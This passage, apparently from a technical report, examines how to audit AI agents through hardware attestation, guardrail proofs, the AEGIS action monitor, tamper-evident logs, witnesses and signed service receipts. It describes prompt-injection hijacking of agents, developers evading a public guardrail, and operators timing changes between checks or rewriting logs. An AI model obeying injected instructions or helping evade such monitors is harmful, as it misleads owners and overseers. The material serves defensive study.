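Intel replied to the first two attacks that its memory encryption was never meant to stop an attacker with physical access, as it had stated in 2021. It did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, but it pointed to a feature of newer processors that adds some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD also places physical attacks out of scope and announces no planned mitigation. Yet AMD has sometimes done more than its stated scope requires. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for a different problem that also needs physical access.

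Schneier objects that these products are supposed to withstand physical access. The makers can point to documents that exclude it, but that leaves out the case the buyer cares about most, in which the party under suspicion owns the machine.

The flaw behind Battering RAM and TEE.fail is unlikely to be fixed soon. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, traces both attacks to a design choice in memory encryption that only new hardware can change, and considers it unrealistic to wait for that hardware. In September 2026, researchers disclosed DDRop, another physical attack, which uses equipment costing under $200. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that it let them forge attestations on Intel's protected virtual machines and had more limited effects on AMD's. Both companies again called it out of scope.

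The most practical response is to keep the machine away from anyone with a reason to attack it. *Attestable Audit* recommends a neutral host and suggests cloud providers, which guard their data centres closely. The buyer then needs evidence of where the server is, which ordinary attestation doesn't supply. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection. None stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine, SC Media reports.

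Sakurai addresses this with a certificate from the organisation that manages the machine. The organisation records each processor's unique identifier and signs it, and the verifier checks that the same identifier appears in the attestation. A key stolen from a processor elsewhere fails this check, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that other processor. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests on Intel machines. Intel and AMD have similar schemes for their own processors, and AMD's is intended for cloud providers. Rezabek and colleagues instead link the attestation to a TPM that the cloud provider certifies, which takes 300 to 550 milliseconds according to figures Sakurai cites. Even the slower method would hardly affect the purchasing agent, which needs the check only at start-up.

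Both designs require the buyer to also trust the managing organisation. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by attacking its own servers. That is plausible when the provider is large and the payment is small, but the argument doesn't help if the hosting firm certifies its own machines. Physical security also doesn't protect against every attack on attestation. In April 2026, Tom's Hardware reported on a flaw that let a malicious cloud host forge AMD attestations without touching the hardware. AMD issued updates for the flaw.

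### An attested guardrail can accompany unsafe conduct

With sound hardware and a trustworthy compiler, an attestation identifies a program. If the program follows fixed steps, this largely establishes what it will do. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) points out that an agent's steps emerge from the model's reasoning, so nobody can specify them fully when the machine measures the software. If an agent follows hidden instructions in a supplier's message, the harness and the model still have the hashes that the buyer approved. Otsuka and colleagues observe that a trusted execution environment will run a hijacked agent as faithfully as a sound one.

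*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for attesting that a safety check ran, for agents whose developers want to keep their prompts and other details private. The check is a guardrail, software that tests an agent's messages or tool calls against safety rules. The developer places a public guardrail inside a trusted execution environment, which measures it, and then loads the private agent. All of the agent's inputs and outputs pass through the guardrail program. For each response, the environment signs the program's measurement together with a hash of the user's input and the response. The user can then verify that this guardrail ran before the response appeared, without seeing the agent.

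Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud. Verification caught all 10 attempts to alter the guardrail's code, all 100 attempts to alter the attestation, and all 100 attempts to alter the response. Running the guardrail and generating responses took 25% to 38% longer in the protected environment than outside it. The four measured slowdowns average about 30%, although the paper's text gives 34%. Producing an attestation added about a tenth of a second. The machine cost about $4.60 a day, 18.5 times as much as a basic one at 25 cents, mainly because the protected environment needs more memory.

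The guardrails were much less reliable than the proof that they had run. The one for unsafe content, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, so the rest could pass with a valid proof attached. It also ran behind another company's API, so the attestation did not cover its weights. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can study it and search for harmful responses that it accepts. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial-news agent that gets past its guardrail and misleads users while presenting a genuine proof. They warn against advertising the system as proof of safety.

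Their best reply is that users should insist on guardrails that researchers have tested widely, and that the measured program should accept prompts but not executable code from the developer, since such code might bypass the guardrail from inside the protected environment. These precautions prevent a developer from skipping the check or choosing a useless one, but a determined developer can still practise getting past the approved guardrail in private.

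### Changes after launch

An agent that starts in an approved state can leave it within minutes. It may load new tools, receive a different prompt, or store a supplier's false claim in its memory and act on it later.

Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest, as a direction for research, fixing the list of tools at the start of a session and measuring every tool with the rest of the software. This would show that nobody had altered the tools since their approval and that the agent could load no others. The tools could still be unsafe in combination. A tool that reads customer files and one that sends email may each be harmless, but an agent with both can leak the files. The purchasing agent would also have to restart whenever it needed a new tool.

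The verifier could also repeat the attestation during the day. Suppose it checks the server every 60 minutes, and someone replaces the agent's prompt for 20 minutes and then restores it. If the change begins at a random time, the chance that a check falls within those 20 minutes is 20/60, or 1/3. An operator who knows the schedule can reduce that chance to zero by making the change just after one check and undoing it before the next.

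Choosing one random minute in each hour only partly solves this, because after the check the operator knows there will be no other until the next hour. The verifier can avoid this by making a check equally likely at every moment, regardless of when the last one took place. With an average of one check an hour, the chance of seeing a 20-minute change is then `1 - e^(-20/60)`, or about 28%, whenever the operator makes it. Raising that to 95% would take about nine checks an hour. The problem is smaller for files that the harness hashes before loading, because their measurements stay in the register until the machine restarts. Repeated checks matter most for material that can change without leaving such a trace, such as memory in an outside database.

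### AEGIS: attesting actions

A monitor can instead record actions as they happen and compare them with what the job allows. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a system that does this for agents on high-performance computing clusters, where many users share storage and machines. Each agent receives a signed profile, tied to its job, that lists the files, network addresses and tools it may use and limits how much data it may send. Software on each machine watches the agent's requests to the operating system, such as requests to open a file, connect to a server or start a program, and sends a signed summary to a central verifier every second. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, cut off its access to files, suspend the job or end it.

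Li and colleagues tested four attacks. In three, hidden instructions reached the agent through a shared data file, temporary storage shared with another user, or the output of a compromised tool. In the fourth, one agent left sensitive data in a shared location for another to send out. They ran each attack three times on a single 256-core server, and AEGIS detected all 12. The median delay was about half a second, because the attacks began midway through the one-second reporting interval. Between 50 and 519 bytes typically leaked before detection. With reports every ten seconds, AEGIS still detected all four kinds of attack, but the delay rose to five seconds. Because the monitor runs continuously between reports, a longer interval delays detection without creating the gaps that periodic checks leave. At the one-second setting, verification used about 0.04% of the processor's time.

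A controlled simulation also replayed the attacks to compare AEGIS with other defences. A filter for outgoing data, an audit of file access and a strict sandbox each detected two of the four attacks. Software that analysed each agent separately detected none. AEGIS detected all four, but in this simulation it caught the compromised tool only with an optional list of known attack patterns, which is off by default. The result is therefore little evidence that AEGIS can detect tools that carry unfamiliar instructions.

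AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 legitimate actions in six simulated workflows. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the actions were independent, a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7% would be consistent with this result at 95% confidence. At that rate, the purchasing agent's 1,000 daily actions could produce about 70 false alarms a day.

The design assumes that the operating system's core, the monitoring software and the job scheduler are all trustworthy, but the hosting firm controls all three on its own servers. AEGIS could help the firm catch a hijacked agent, but the buyer would receive signed summaries from software that the firm could alter. Running the monitor and the operating system inside an attested virtual machine would reduce this problem, although Li and colleagues did not test this. The audit also depends on what the agent's profile covers. AEGIS records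 which server an agent contacts and how much data it sends, but it doesn't read encrypted messages. If the purchasing agent's profile allowed it to contact the bank, an instruction to pay 4,800 euros without approval would look much like any other payment.

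## Logs that reveal tampering, and witnesses that prevent split histories

The auditor knows from the attestation which harness started on Monday morning. The harness then writes 1,000 entries on a server that the hosting firm controls, so by Friday the firm has had four days to change them. Cryptographers have worked on versions of this problem since 1991, when Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed that a timestamping service link each document's hash to the one before, so that even the service could not backdate a document. In 1999, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey used hash chains to protect logs on machines that an intruder might take over. In 2009, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed how a tree of hashes makes such a log quick to check. Most designs for agent logs combine these ideas.

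### Hash chains and Merkle trees

In a hash chain, the harness writes the hash of the previous entry, `prev_i = H(e_(i-1))`, into each new entry `e_i`. To check entry 612 against the final log head, the auditor also needs the 388 entries after it. This is slow in a log of millions of entries, and the auditor sees many unrelated entries.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, shortens the check. Suppose a log has eight entries. The harness hashes each entry to get `h1` to `h8`, then hashes the results in pairs until only one is left:

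- `h12 = H(h1 || h2)`, and likewise `h34`, `h56` and `h78`
- `h1234 = H(h12 || h34)` and `h5678 = H(h56 || h78)`
- `root = H(h1234 || h5678)`

The harness signs the root as the log head. If entry 6 is the 4,800-euro payment, the hosting firm gives the auditor that entry and three hashes (`h5`, `h78` and `h1234`), which are called an inclusion proof. The auditor hashes the entry to get `h6`, combines it with `h5` to get `h56`, combines that with `h78` to get `h5678`, and combines `h1234` with `h5678`. If the result equals the signed root, the payment was in the log in exactly this form.

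Doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to the proof. The purchasing agent's 1,000 entries need a tree of ten levels, since 2^10 is 1,024. A proof therefore takes about 10 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 320 bytes. For a million entries, a proof would take 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a later log head extends an earlier one. Suppose an outsider stored the head when the log had six entries, which was `H(h1234 || h56)`. The log now has eight, and the firm supplies `h1234`, `h56` and `h78`. The outsider recomputes the old head from the first two hashes and compares it with the stored one, then computes `H(h1234 || H(h56 || h78))` and compares it with the new head. Both match only if the first six entries are unchanged, and the outsider does not have to read any of them.

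### A common format for entries

These checks work only if the harness and the auditor hash exactly the same bytes. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), one person's draft that the IETF has not endorsed, proposes a standard format for this purpose. Each record includes the agent, the session, the action, its outcome and the previous record's hash. The format uses JSON, a text format that allows the same data to be written with different spacing or order, so the draft prescribes a single form for hashing. Signatures and outside timestamps are optional.

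The March 2026 version did not specify when the harness had to write a record, so the harness could make a payment, write an approval afterwards, and still comply. The August revision requires the recorder to log a refusal before the action would have run. In high-risk systems, it must also log the authorisation before any payment and the outcome afterwards. The recorder itself labels each record as written before or after the action, so the label could be false. An outside timestamp on the authorisation, earlier than the bank's record of the payment, would be better evidence that the authorisation came first.

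Sharif argues that a component independent of the agent, such as a gateway, should write the records and sign them with its own key because it has no incentive to omit or alter them. This is true if the bank or another outside party runs the gateway. If the hosting firm runs both the agent and the gateway, a separate gateway protects the log from a misbehaving agent but not from the firm. The same limit applies to IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), a draft for the proposed agent protocol AGTP, in which the platform that governs the agents signs the log.

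### Re-sealing a log, and what an outside copy changes

If nobody outside the hosting firm holds an earlier log head, the firm can re-seal the log quickly. After deleting entry 612, which recorded the supplier's cheaper offer, it would renumber the 388 later entries, recompute their hashes and sign a new head. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a speed of about 48 microseconds an entry for their recorder. At that speed, the firm would have a consistent log of 999 entries in about 19 milliseconds.

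If the signing key never leaves the attested harness, the firm can't sign the new head itself, but it can still use an old one. If the harness signed a head after entry 600, the firm can delete all later entries, present that head and claim that the agent stopped there.

A witness can prevent both by storing the number of entries in the log and the hash at its head. *Halo-record*, the open-source logging package described by Help Net Security, relies on this. Suppose the buyer's accountant stores the count and the head on Monday evening. The 999-entry log then has the wrong count, and so does the log that stops at entry 600. If the firm adds an invented entry to bring the total back to 1,000, the head is wrong. The accountant stores only a few dozen bytes and never sees the entries. But a witness that the firm runs itself gives the buyer no assurance. The firm can also rewrite, without detection,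 any entries it has added since the witness last stored a head. That could be all 1,000 entries if the witness stores one head a day, or about 100 if it stores one an hour over a ten-hour day.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) grade the integrity of agent records on a four-level scale. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry undetected. A level 1 log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes link them. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures so that a third party can verify the log without relying on the system that produced it. Only two of the existing approaches they surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. Delay is a weak reason to omit it, since in their tests checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

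The scale is useful for comparing products, but even its top level doesn't provide strong enough evidence for a dispute with an operator. A hosting firm that holds its own signing key can re-seal and re-sign a level 3 log as easily as a level 2 one. If an outsider stored the log's head every hour, even an unsigned log would be better evidence for the buyer than a signed log that never left the firm.

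Keeping copies of a log elsewhere cannot ensure that entries written after a break-in are true. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the logging machine replaces its secret key with a hash of that key after every entry and erases the old one. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the first key and can derive the rest. An intruder who breaks in at noon finds the noon key but cannot work backwards to the keys that protect the morning's entries. From noon onwards, the intruder can log anything. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the same limit for agents. Their recorder preserves what the machine wrote before the takeover but guarantees nothing about what it writes afterwards.

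This limit is more serious in the buyer's dispute than in an ordinary break-in. The hosting firm controlled the server from the start, so unless the attestation is sound, there are no trustworthy early entries to preserve.

### Split histories and the number of witnesses

The hosting firm might also keep two logs. They are identical up to entry 611, after which one contains the supplier's cheaper offer and the other does not. The firm shows the first to its regulator and the second to the buyer. Each log's head, signatures and inclusion proofs are valid. If the regulator and the buyer rely on different witnesses, the firm can give each witness the matching version. This is a split history, which the literature calls equivocation. The regulator and the buyer would discover it by comparing heads, but they may have no reason to talk to each other.

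Witness signing removes the need for users to compare log heads with each other. They all agree to accept a head only if enough witnesses from a fixed list have signed it. Each witness stores the last head it signed for that log and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. An honest witness therefore never signs heads from both branches of a split history.

How many signatures are enough? Suppose there are `n` witnesses, a head needs `k` signatures, and `f` witnesses are dishonest or have lost control of their keys. Two conflicting heads need `k` signatures each, or `2k` in total. Since there are only `n` witnesses, at least `2k - n` of them must have signed both. Only dishonest witnesses do that, so conflicting heads cannot both pass if

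`2k - n > f`

With seven witnesses and five required signatures, the firm can get both heads accepted only if at least `2 × 5 - 7 = 3` witnesses sign both. Two dishonest witnesses are therefore too few. Three are enough, because they can sign both heads while two of the four honest witnesses sign one head and two sign the other.

Requiring more signatures makes a split harder, but it also means that fewer absent witnesses are enough to stop the log. If the two dishonest witnesses refuse to sign, all five honest ones have to be online. For the log to continue without the dishonest witnesses' signatures, `k` can be at most `n - f`. Together with the rule above, this requires `n` to be greater than `3f`. A log with seven witnesses can therefore tolerate two dishonest ones, but tolerating three would take at least ten witnesses.

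This calculation assumes that the witnesses act independently. If one company controls three of the seven, that company alone can make a split history possible. The rule also protects only readers who check signatures against the same list of witnesses. Agent protocols have been slow to settle these details. For instance, the AGTP-LOG draft leaves the definition of witnesses to a future revision.

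### Certificate Transparency

The largest working precedent is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Browsers accept certificates from many authorities, and a careless or hacked authority could issue an impostor a certificate for a bank's domain without the bank's knowledge. Public logs let the bank watch for certificates issued for its domain. Browsers enforce the system. Chrome, for example, rejects a public certificate that lacks signed promises from approved logs to include it.

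The original design dates from 2013 and no longer suits the size of the web. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) explains why Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit certificate authority, decided to close its logs of this type. Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013. Its logs cost nearly a million dollars a year to run, mostly because they kept entries in large databases, and one test log failed when it reached a database's size limit. The old design also let log operators promise to add a certificate later, usually within 24 hours, and several important logs missed that deadline.

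The newer design adds the certificate before returning the promise, and publishes the tree as fixed files of 256 items each, which ordinary web storage can serve. The first such log costs about $10,000 a year, according to its designer, cited by Feisty Duck. Let's Encrypt made its old logs read-only, and in January McPherrin (2026) confirmed in *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes* that the last of them would close at the end of February. Logs have also come to cover more certificates, and DigiCert, another authority, reports that Chrome's rules required authorities to log all public web certificates by 15 June 2026. Reading all the logs means handling a lot of data. One monitoring company's copy takes up 51 terabytes, according to a post on agwa.name.

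*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Westerbaan, Valenta and Valsorda, 2026) describes a replacement, already under way, that builds the public log into the certificate. At present, an authority signs a certificate and then logs it. Under the new scheme, it first enters the certificate in its own log and then signs the log head, and the website shows browsers an inclusion proof. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) schedules the first public certificates of this kind for early 2027 and opens the scheme to more authorities in the third quarter.

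Chrome plans to require a second signature from a mirror, a separate organisation that keeps a full copy of the authority's log. DeBlasio (2026), in *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like*, writes that authorities will have to run these mirrors at first, because few others have a reason to. Requiring only one signature out of several mirrors does not satisfy the witness rule, because an authority could show different histories to two honest mirrors and get a signature from each. Monitors that read all the mirrors would notice the difference, so a split is possible but hard to hide for long.

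The parties that receive an agent's instructions could enforce logging, as browsers do for certificates. If the bank refused any payment instruction without an inclusion proof under a witnessed log head, the hosting firm could not make the 4,800-euro payment without logging it first. This would cover only actions that go through a party willing to refuse unlogged instructions.

### Agent Flight Recorder

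*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler and colleagues, September 2026) is the most thoroughly measured of these designs for agents. For each action, it records what the model proposed, which policy checks ran and their results, who approved the action, what actually ran, what changed, which sources the agent had read, which code was loaded, and which other agent had delegated the task. For the 4,800-euro payment, the auditor could compare the amount the model proposed with the amount the harness sent to the bank.

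The recorder links the events in a hash chain and groups every 100 into a Merkle tree. If `M_t` is the root of the t-th tree, the recorder computes

`R_t = H(M_t || R_(t-1))`

and publishes `R_t` on a blockchain together with a pointer to the one before. If the firm removes a whole group of 100 events, the next pointer has nothing to match. An event that never entered its group leaves no such gap.

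To test detection, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions, including the last two. These are the shares of attempts that each set of layers caught:

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
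| Reordering events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Splitting the history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed edits and deletions at the end of the log, because the last event has no successor to hold its hash. The Merkle tree caught these changes because the recorder had already committed to the last event when it sealed the group. No check within a single log could detect a split history, because both branches were valid. Detecting one required comparing the second branch with the roots published for the first. There were no false alarms.

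The perfect scores apply to an attacker who leaves the other stored hashes alone. An operator who deleted an event and re-sealed both the chain and the trees would pass every check except the comparison with an outside copy. Detecting tampering by the hosting firm therefore depends much more on anchoring than the table suggests.

The recorder took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Protection and the more detailed format together added about 28 microseconds and 240 bytes. Sealing a group and preparing the blockchain transaction took about 30 milliseconds, once every 100 events. For the purchasing agent, a day's log would be about half a megabyte. These figures come from generated workloads. Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed 38 events from five real runs of a coding agent, where the extra time was about 14 microseconds.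 That sample included no approvals and no delegation between agents, the events the buyer would care about most.

They also planted failures in synthetic logs and searched for them. In one test, a text search of a plain log for policy checks returned 79 matches, one of them relevant, while a search by field in the structured log returned only the relevant one. Some of that advantage comes from the search software, and a mature commercial audit system would probably have done better than the plain log.

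The price of anchoring depends almost entirely on the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation used by 100 transactions on a test network, then projected fees for Ethereum itself and for a cheaper "layer 2" network that processes transactions in bulk and settles them on Ethereum. For 100,000 events at one event a second, the projections were:

| Events per log head | Time left open to rewriting | Ethereum | Layer 2 network |
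|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

At 100 events per head, the purchasing agent's daily cost would rise from two cents to about $69 on Ethereum. Fees and the price of Ethereum's currency both fluctuate, but with a 3,000-fold difference, few firms would choose Ethereum itself for routine records.

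### Where to publish the log head

A firm can also send its log heads to a timestamping authority, which signs each hash together with the time, proving that the log head existed by then. Timestamping does not prevent a split history, because the authority has no reason to compare one hash with another. The hosting firm could keep two conflicting logs, have the heads of both timestamped at 17:00 on Monday, and show each reader one log with its matching timestamp.

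A shared transparency log puts all the heads in one public tree. The buyer can search the tree for a second head from the same agent, and witnesses can keep the tree from splitting. The parties have to agree on the log beforehand and rely on its operator to stay in business or on somebody else to keep a copy.

A public blockchain gives all its readers the same sequence of entries without a chosen operator, but everyone must still know before the agent starts which account the hosting firm will publish from. Otherwise the firm could give the buyer one account to check and the regulator another, and both checks would succeed. If the firm publishes two conflicting heads for the same group of events from one account, the rule in *Agent Flight Recorder* is to accept the earlier one and treat the later one as evidence of misconduct. The firm may also publish late, which gives it more time to rewrite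 the log, so somebody has to watch for missing heads.

Bindschaedler and colleagues compared these options on paper, without measuring the alternatives. As a rough guide, one of the newer certificate logs costs $10,000 a year to run, which would anchor about 436 million events on the layer 2 network, enough for some 1,200 purchasing agents working every day. A small group of firms would therefore pay less in blockchain fees than for a dedicated log. A log shared by many firms could cost each of them less, and it can also store the entries, which the blockchain anchors cannot.

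In the purchasing agent's case, the buyer, the bank and the supplier all know about one another before the agent starts, so they can agree on a few witnesses. This would deal with split histories directly, and a blockchain would add little.

### Keeping entries private

Certificate Transparency publishes every entry in full and permanently. Certera's *Chrome Policy Update 2026* warns that universal logging exposes the names of internal systems and unreleased products, with no way to withdraw them. An agent's log would reveal much more, such as the buyer's suppliers, prices and negotiating limits. Most agent designs therefore publish only hashes.

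Hashes can still give information away. Sharif's format replaces the details of a tool call with a hash, which nobody can reverse directly but which someone may be able to match by guessing. If the details of a payment are only an account number and an amount, someone who knows the account can hash every amount up to 10,000 euros, in cents, and look for a match. A laptop can make those million guesses in about a second. Adding a long random value to the details before hashing them prevents this, as long as the firm keeps that value secret until an audit. If a log head is published every 100 events, a competitor could also tell from the timing how busy the purchasing agent had been.

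*Agent Flight Recorder* lets the firm show an auditor some events without the rest. It encrypts the details of every event under a separate key, and derives those keys in two steps from one master secret:

`K_t = HKDF(master, t)`

`k_(t,i) = HKDF(K_t, i)`

HKDF is a standard function that derives new keys from old ones and cannot be run backwards. `K_t` is the key for the t-th group of 100 events, and `k_(t,i)` is the key for event `i` within it. To settle the 4,800-euro dispute, the firm might hand over the event keys for the offer, the approval and the payment. The auditor decrypts these events, checks that their contents match the hashes in the log, and verifies each inclusion proof. The three keys do not reveal `K_t` or any other event. But if a court ordered the firm to hand over `K_t`, it could read the whole group.

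Selective disclosure also lets the firm choose what the auditor sees. The three events may be genuine, but a fourth that the firm did not mention may record the buyer's cancellation. The auditor should ask for the unencrypted outline of the whole session, which lists the time and tool of each event, and use it to decide which keys to request.

Privacy law may require the firm to erase personal data from a log that it is not supposed to change. If the details are encrypted, the firm can destroy the key instead of the data and leave the hashes intact. Deleting one event's key is not enough, because the firm can derive it again from `K_t`, and can derive `K_t` from the master secret.

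Sharif's format instead replaces the erased record with a "tombstone" that keeps the original's hash, so that the next record still has something to match. But the auditor can no longer recompute the erased record's hash, and so cannot check that the tombstone's link to the preceding record is the original one. The firm could rewrite the earlier entries and adjust the link to fit, and an auditor following the draft's verification steps would not detect the change. The format also includes a closing record that contains a hash computed over all the links in the session. An auditor who recomputes that hash, and compares the closing record with a copy held outside the firm, would find the change.

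### When signatures age

Companies may have to keep records for years, and a signature can stop being reliable evidence in that time. If a future attacker can work out the hosting firm's private key from its public key, they can sign a false log and date it 2026. An auditor could not tell the false signature from a genuine one.

Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name any algorithms and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Both are moving their own systems by mid-2027 to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, remains confident in its post-quantum standards and urges organisations to adopt them faster.

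Newer signature schemes can fail too. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that its researchers had used a Claude model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme not yet used in any production system. An agent's log should therefore record which scheme it uses and allow that scheme to be replaced.

The standard remedy is to timestamp old records again before their signatures become unsafe. The firm, or preferably someone else who holds a copy, collects the log, its signatures, the certificates behind them and any earlier timestamps. A timestamping authority then signs a hash of the whole collection with a stronger scheme. Suppose this happens in March 2027 and the old scheme fails in 2029. An auditor in 2031 can reason that the old signature already existed in March 2027, when nobody could forge it. Whoever keeps the records has to repeat this before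 the newer scheme weakens. If the hash function is weakening, they also have to hash the original records again with a stronger function, because a new signature on the old hashes is not enough.

Outsiders who stored log heads in 2026 could still use them to detect a rewritten log even if every signature from that year became forgeable, because the check relies on hashes.

Re-timestamping works only if it happens before anyone can forge the old signatures, and the date when forgery becomes possible may be secret. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and they note that other laboratories could find the same weaknesses. Waiting for a public announcement may therefore leave it too late. The safest course is to re-timestamp important logs now and use post-quantum signatures for new ones.

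Those signatures are large. A signature from ML-DSA-44, a NIST-standardised scheme, takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for the scheme in Sharif's draft. Signing each of the purchasing agent's 1,000 daily entries would add 2.4 megabytes a day to a log of half a megabyte. Signing only the log head after every 100 entries would add 24 kilobytes a day, and each entry would still have its inclusion proof.

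The signatures on attestations may be harder to replace, because some of the keys are built into the hardware. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency advised owners of national security systems to prioritise quantum-resistant hardware roots of trust. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. If the hosting firm's processor cannot be updated, the buyer can still have Monday's attestation timestamped under a newer scheme, but every later attestation from that server will carry the older signature.

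## Receipts from services and notarised transcripts

A witness can show that the hosting firm hasn't changed its log since Monday evening, but the harness still wrote every entry. The bank, the supplier and the price feed each received some of the agent's calls, and the firm controls none of these services. A receipt is a record of an agent's call, signed by the service that received it, so the hosting firm cannot forge one.

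Some agent software uses "receipt" for a record that the service did not sign, so an auditor has to check who did. In Basu's *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the agent's own harness signs a receipt for each tool call with a key that the language model cannot read. If the model invents a tool call, the missing receipt exposes it. But the hosting firm runs the harness and holds the key, so it could sign a receipt for a call that never took place.

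### Sello

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) presents Sello, a protocol in which services sign the receipts and publish them in encrypted form. Sello relies on the authorisation token, a signed credential the agent shows each service to prove it may act for its owner.

The buyer creates a pair of encryption keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the buyer's private key can decrypt it. The token contains the public key, and the token's issuer signs the whole token. If the hosting firm swapped in its own key so that it could read the receipts and the buyer could not, the issuer's signature would no longer match. The issuer therefore must be someone other than the hosting firm, such as the buyer.

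When the purchasing agent instructs the bank to pay, the bank takes these steps:

1. It checks the issuer's signature on the token and reads the buyer's public key.
2. It makes the payment or refuses it.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the outcome, and hashes of the instruction and of its own reply.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the buyer's public key, adds a short unencrypted header, and signs both with its own private key.
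5. It sends the result to a witnessed public log named in the token, which returns an inclusion proof.

The header contains a hash of the token, which the buyer can use to find the receipt without the hosting firm's help:

1. The buyer hashes its copy of the token and asks each log it trusts for receipts with that hash.
2. It checks that each receipt names the log that returned it, and verifies the inclusion proof.
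3. It looks up the bank's public key in a registry and checks the signature.
4. It decrypts the receipt.

The receipt would not show the amount unless the bank added it in an optional field. But the buyer can check the amount in the hosting firm's log by hashing the logged instruction and comparing the result with the hash in the receipt.

Encryption hides the receipt's contents, but the header shows which service signed it, so outsiders can count how many receipts the bank issued under one token. The hosting firm has the token and can find all of these receipts, but it cannot read them. If the buyer loses the private key, nobody can read them.

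A complete receipt takes 467 bytes, whatever the size of the action. Figuera timed the software on a laptop, in ten runs of 1,000 receipts each. The median time was about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to verify one. If each of the purchasing agent's 1,000 daily actions produced a receipt, the receipts would take up just under half a megabyte, and the buyer could verify them in about 0.3 seconds.

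These timings exclude network delay because the tests used a simulated log on the same machine. Figuera suggests that a service answer the agent first and submit the receipt in the background. The agent then doesn't have to wait for the log, but a fault at the bank between the two steps could leave a payment without a receipt.

### Why revocation uses the log's time

Suppose a thief steals the bank's signing key on Wednesday and the bank revokes it at noon on Thursday. On Friday the thief signs a false receipt and dates it Monday. If the buyer relied on that date, they would accept the forgery because Monday came before the revocation.

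Sello instead uses the time when the log added the receipt. The log added the forgery on Friday, so the buyer rejects it, while the bank's genuine receipts from Monday remain valid. The rule doesn't catch a forgery that the thief logged before noon on Thursday. The buyer's copy of the registry may also be up to 24 hours old, so the buyer might not learn of the revocation until Friday.

This rule, which Figuera presents as new, has a close precedent in Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. Users can check that a signer's certificate was valid when the signature entered Rekor, Sigstore's public log.

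Sello uses Rekor as its reference log, but the redesigned Rekor no longer suits it well. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the new version does not return signed timestamps and has dropped the entry type for COSE, the signature format that Sello uses. To use the new version, Sello would have to wrap its receipts in another format and get timestamps from a separate service. The revocation rule would still work, because the thief could not backdate those timestamps either.

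### Missing, false and repeated receipts

Sello records only calls to participating services. If the purchasing agent ranked three offers in memory and picked the most expensive, no service saw the ranking, so none could sign a receipt for it. A call to a price feed that doesn't use Sello also goes unrecorded. An empty log may mean that the agent did nothing or that it used only services that don't use Sello.

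Figuera suggests, but has not built, a partial remedy in which chosen services send regular "heartbeat" receipts whether or not the agent calls them. If the heartbeats stopped, the owner would suspect that someone was blocking receipts. The heartbeats would not reveal a call to a service outside the scheme.

A service can also help the operator deceive the owner. For example, the supplier could sign a receipt for a price it never quoted. The buyer's main protection is to compare receipts from different services. A false price is harder to maintain if the bank's receipt shows another amount, but comparison doesn't help if the supplier is the only outside party involved.

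A service can repeat an old receipt too, by encrypting and signing the same event again. Sello counts receipts as one event if they have the same key, token, action, input and output, and the same time to the nearest second. A dishonest supplier could evade this rule by changing the time by a few seconds. It can also merge two genuine events, such as two identical price requests within one second. For a payment, the bank statement would show whether the money left the account once or twice.

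### Who has a reason to sign

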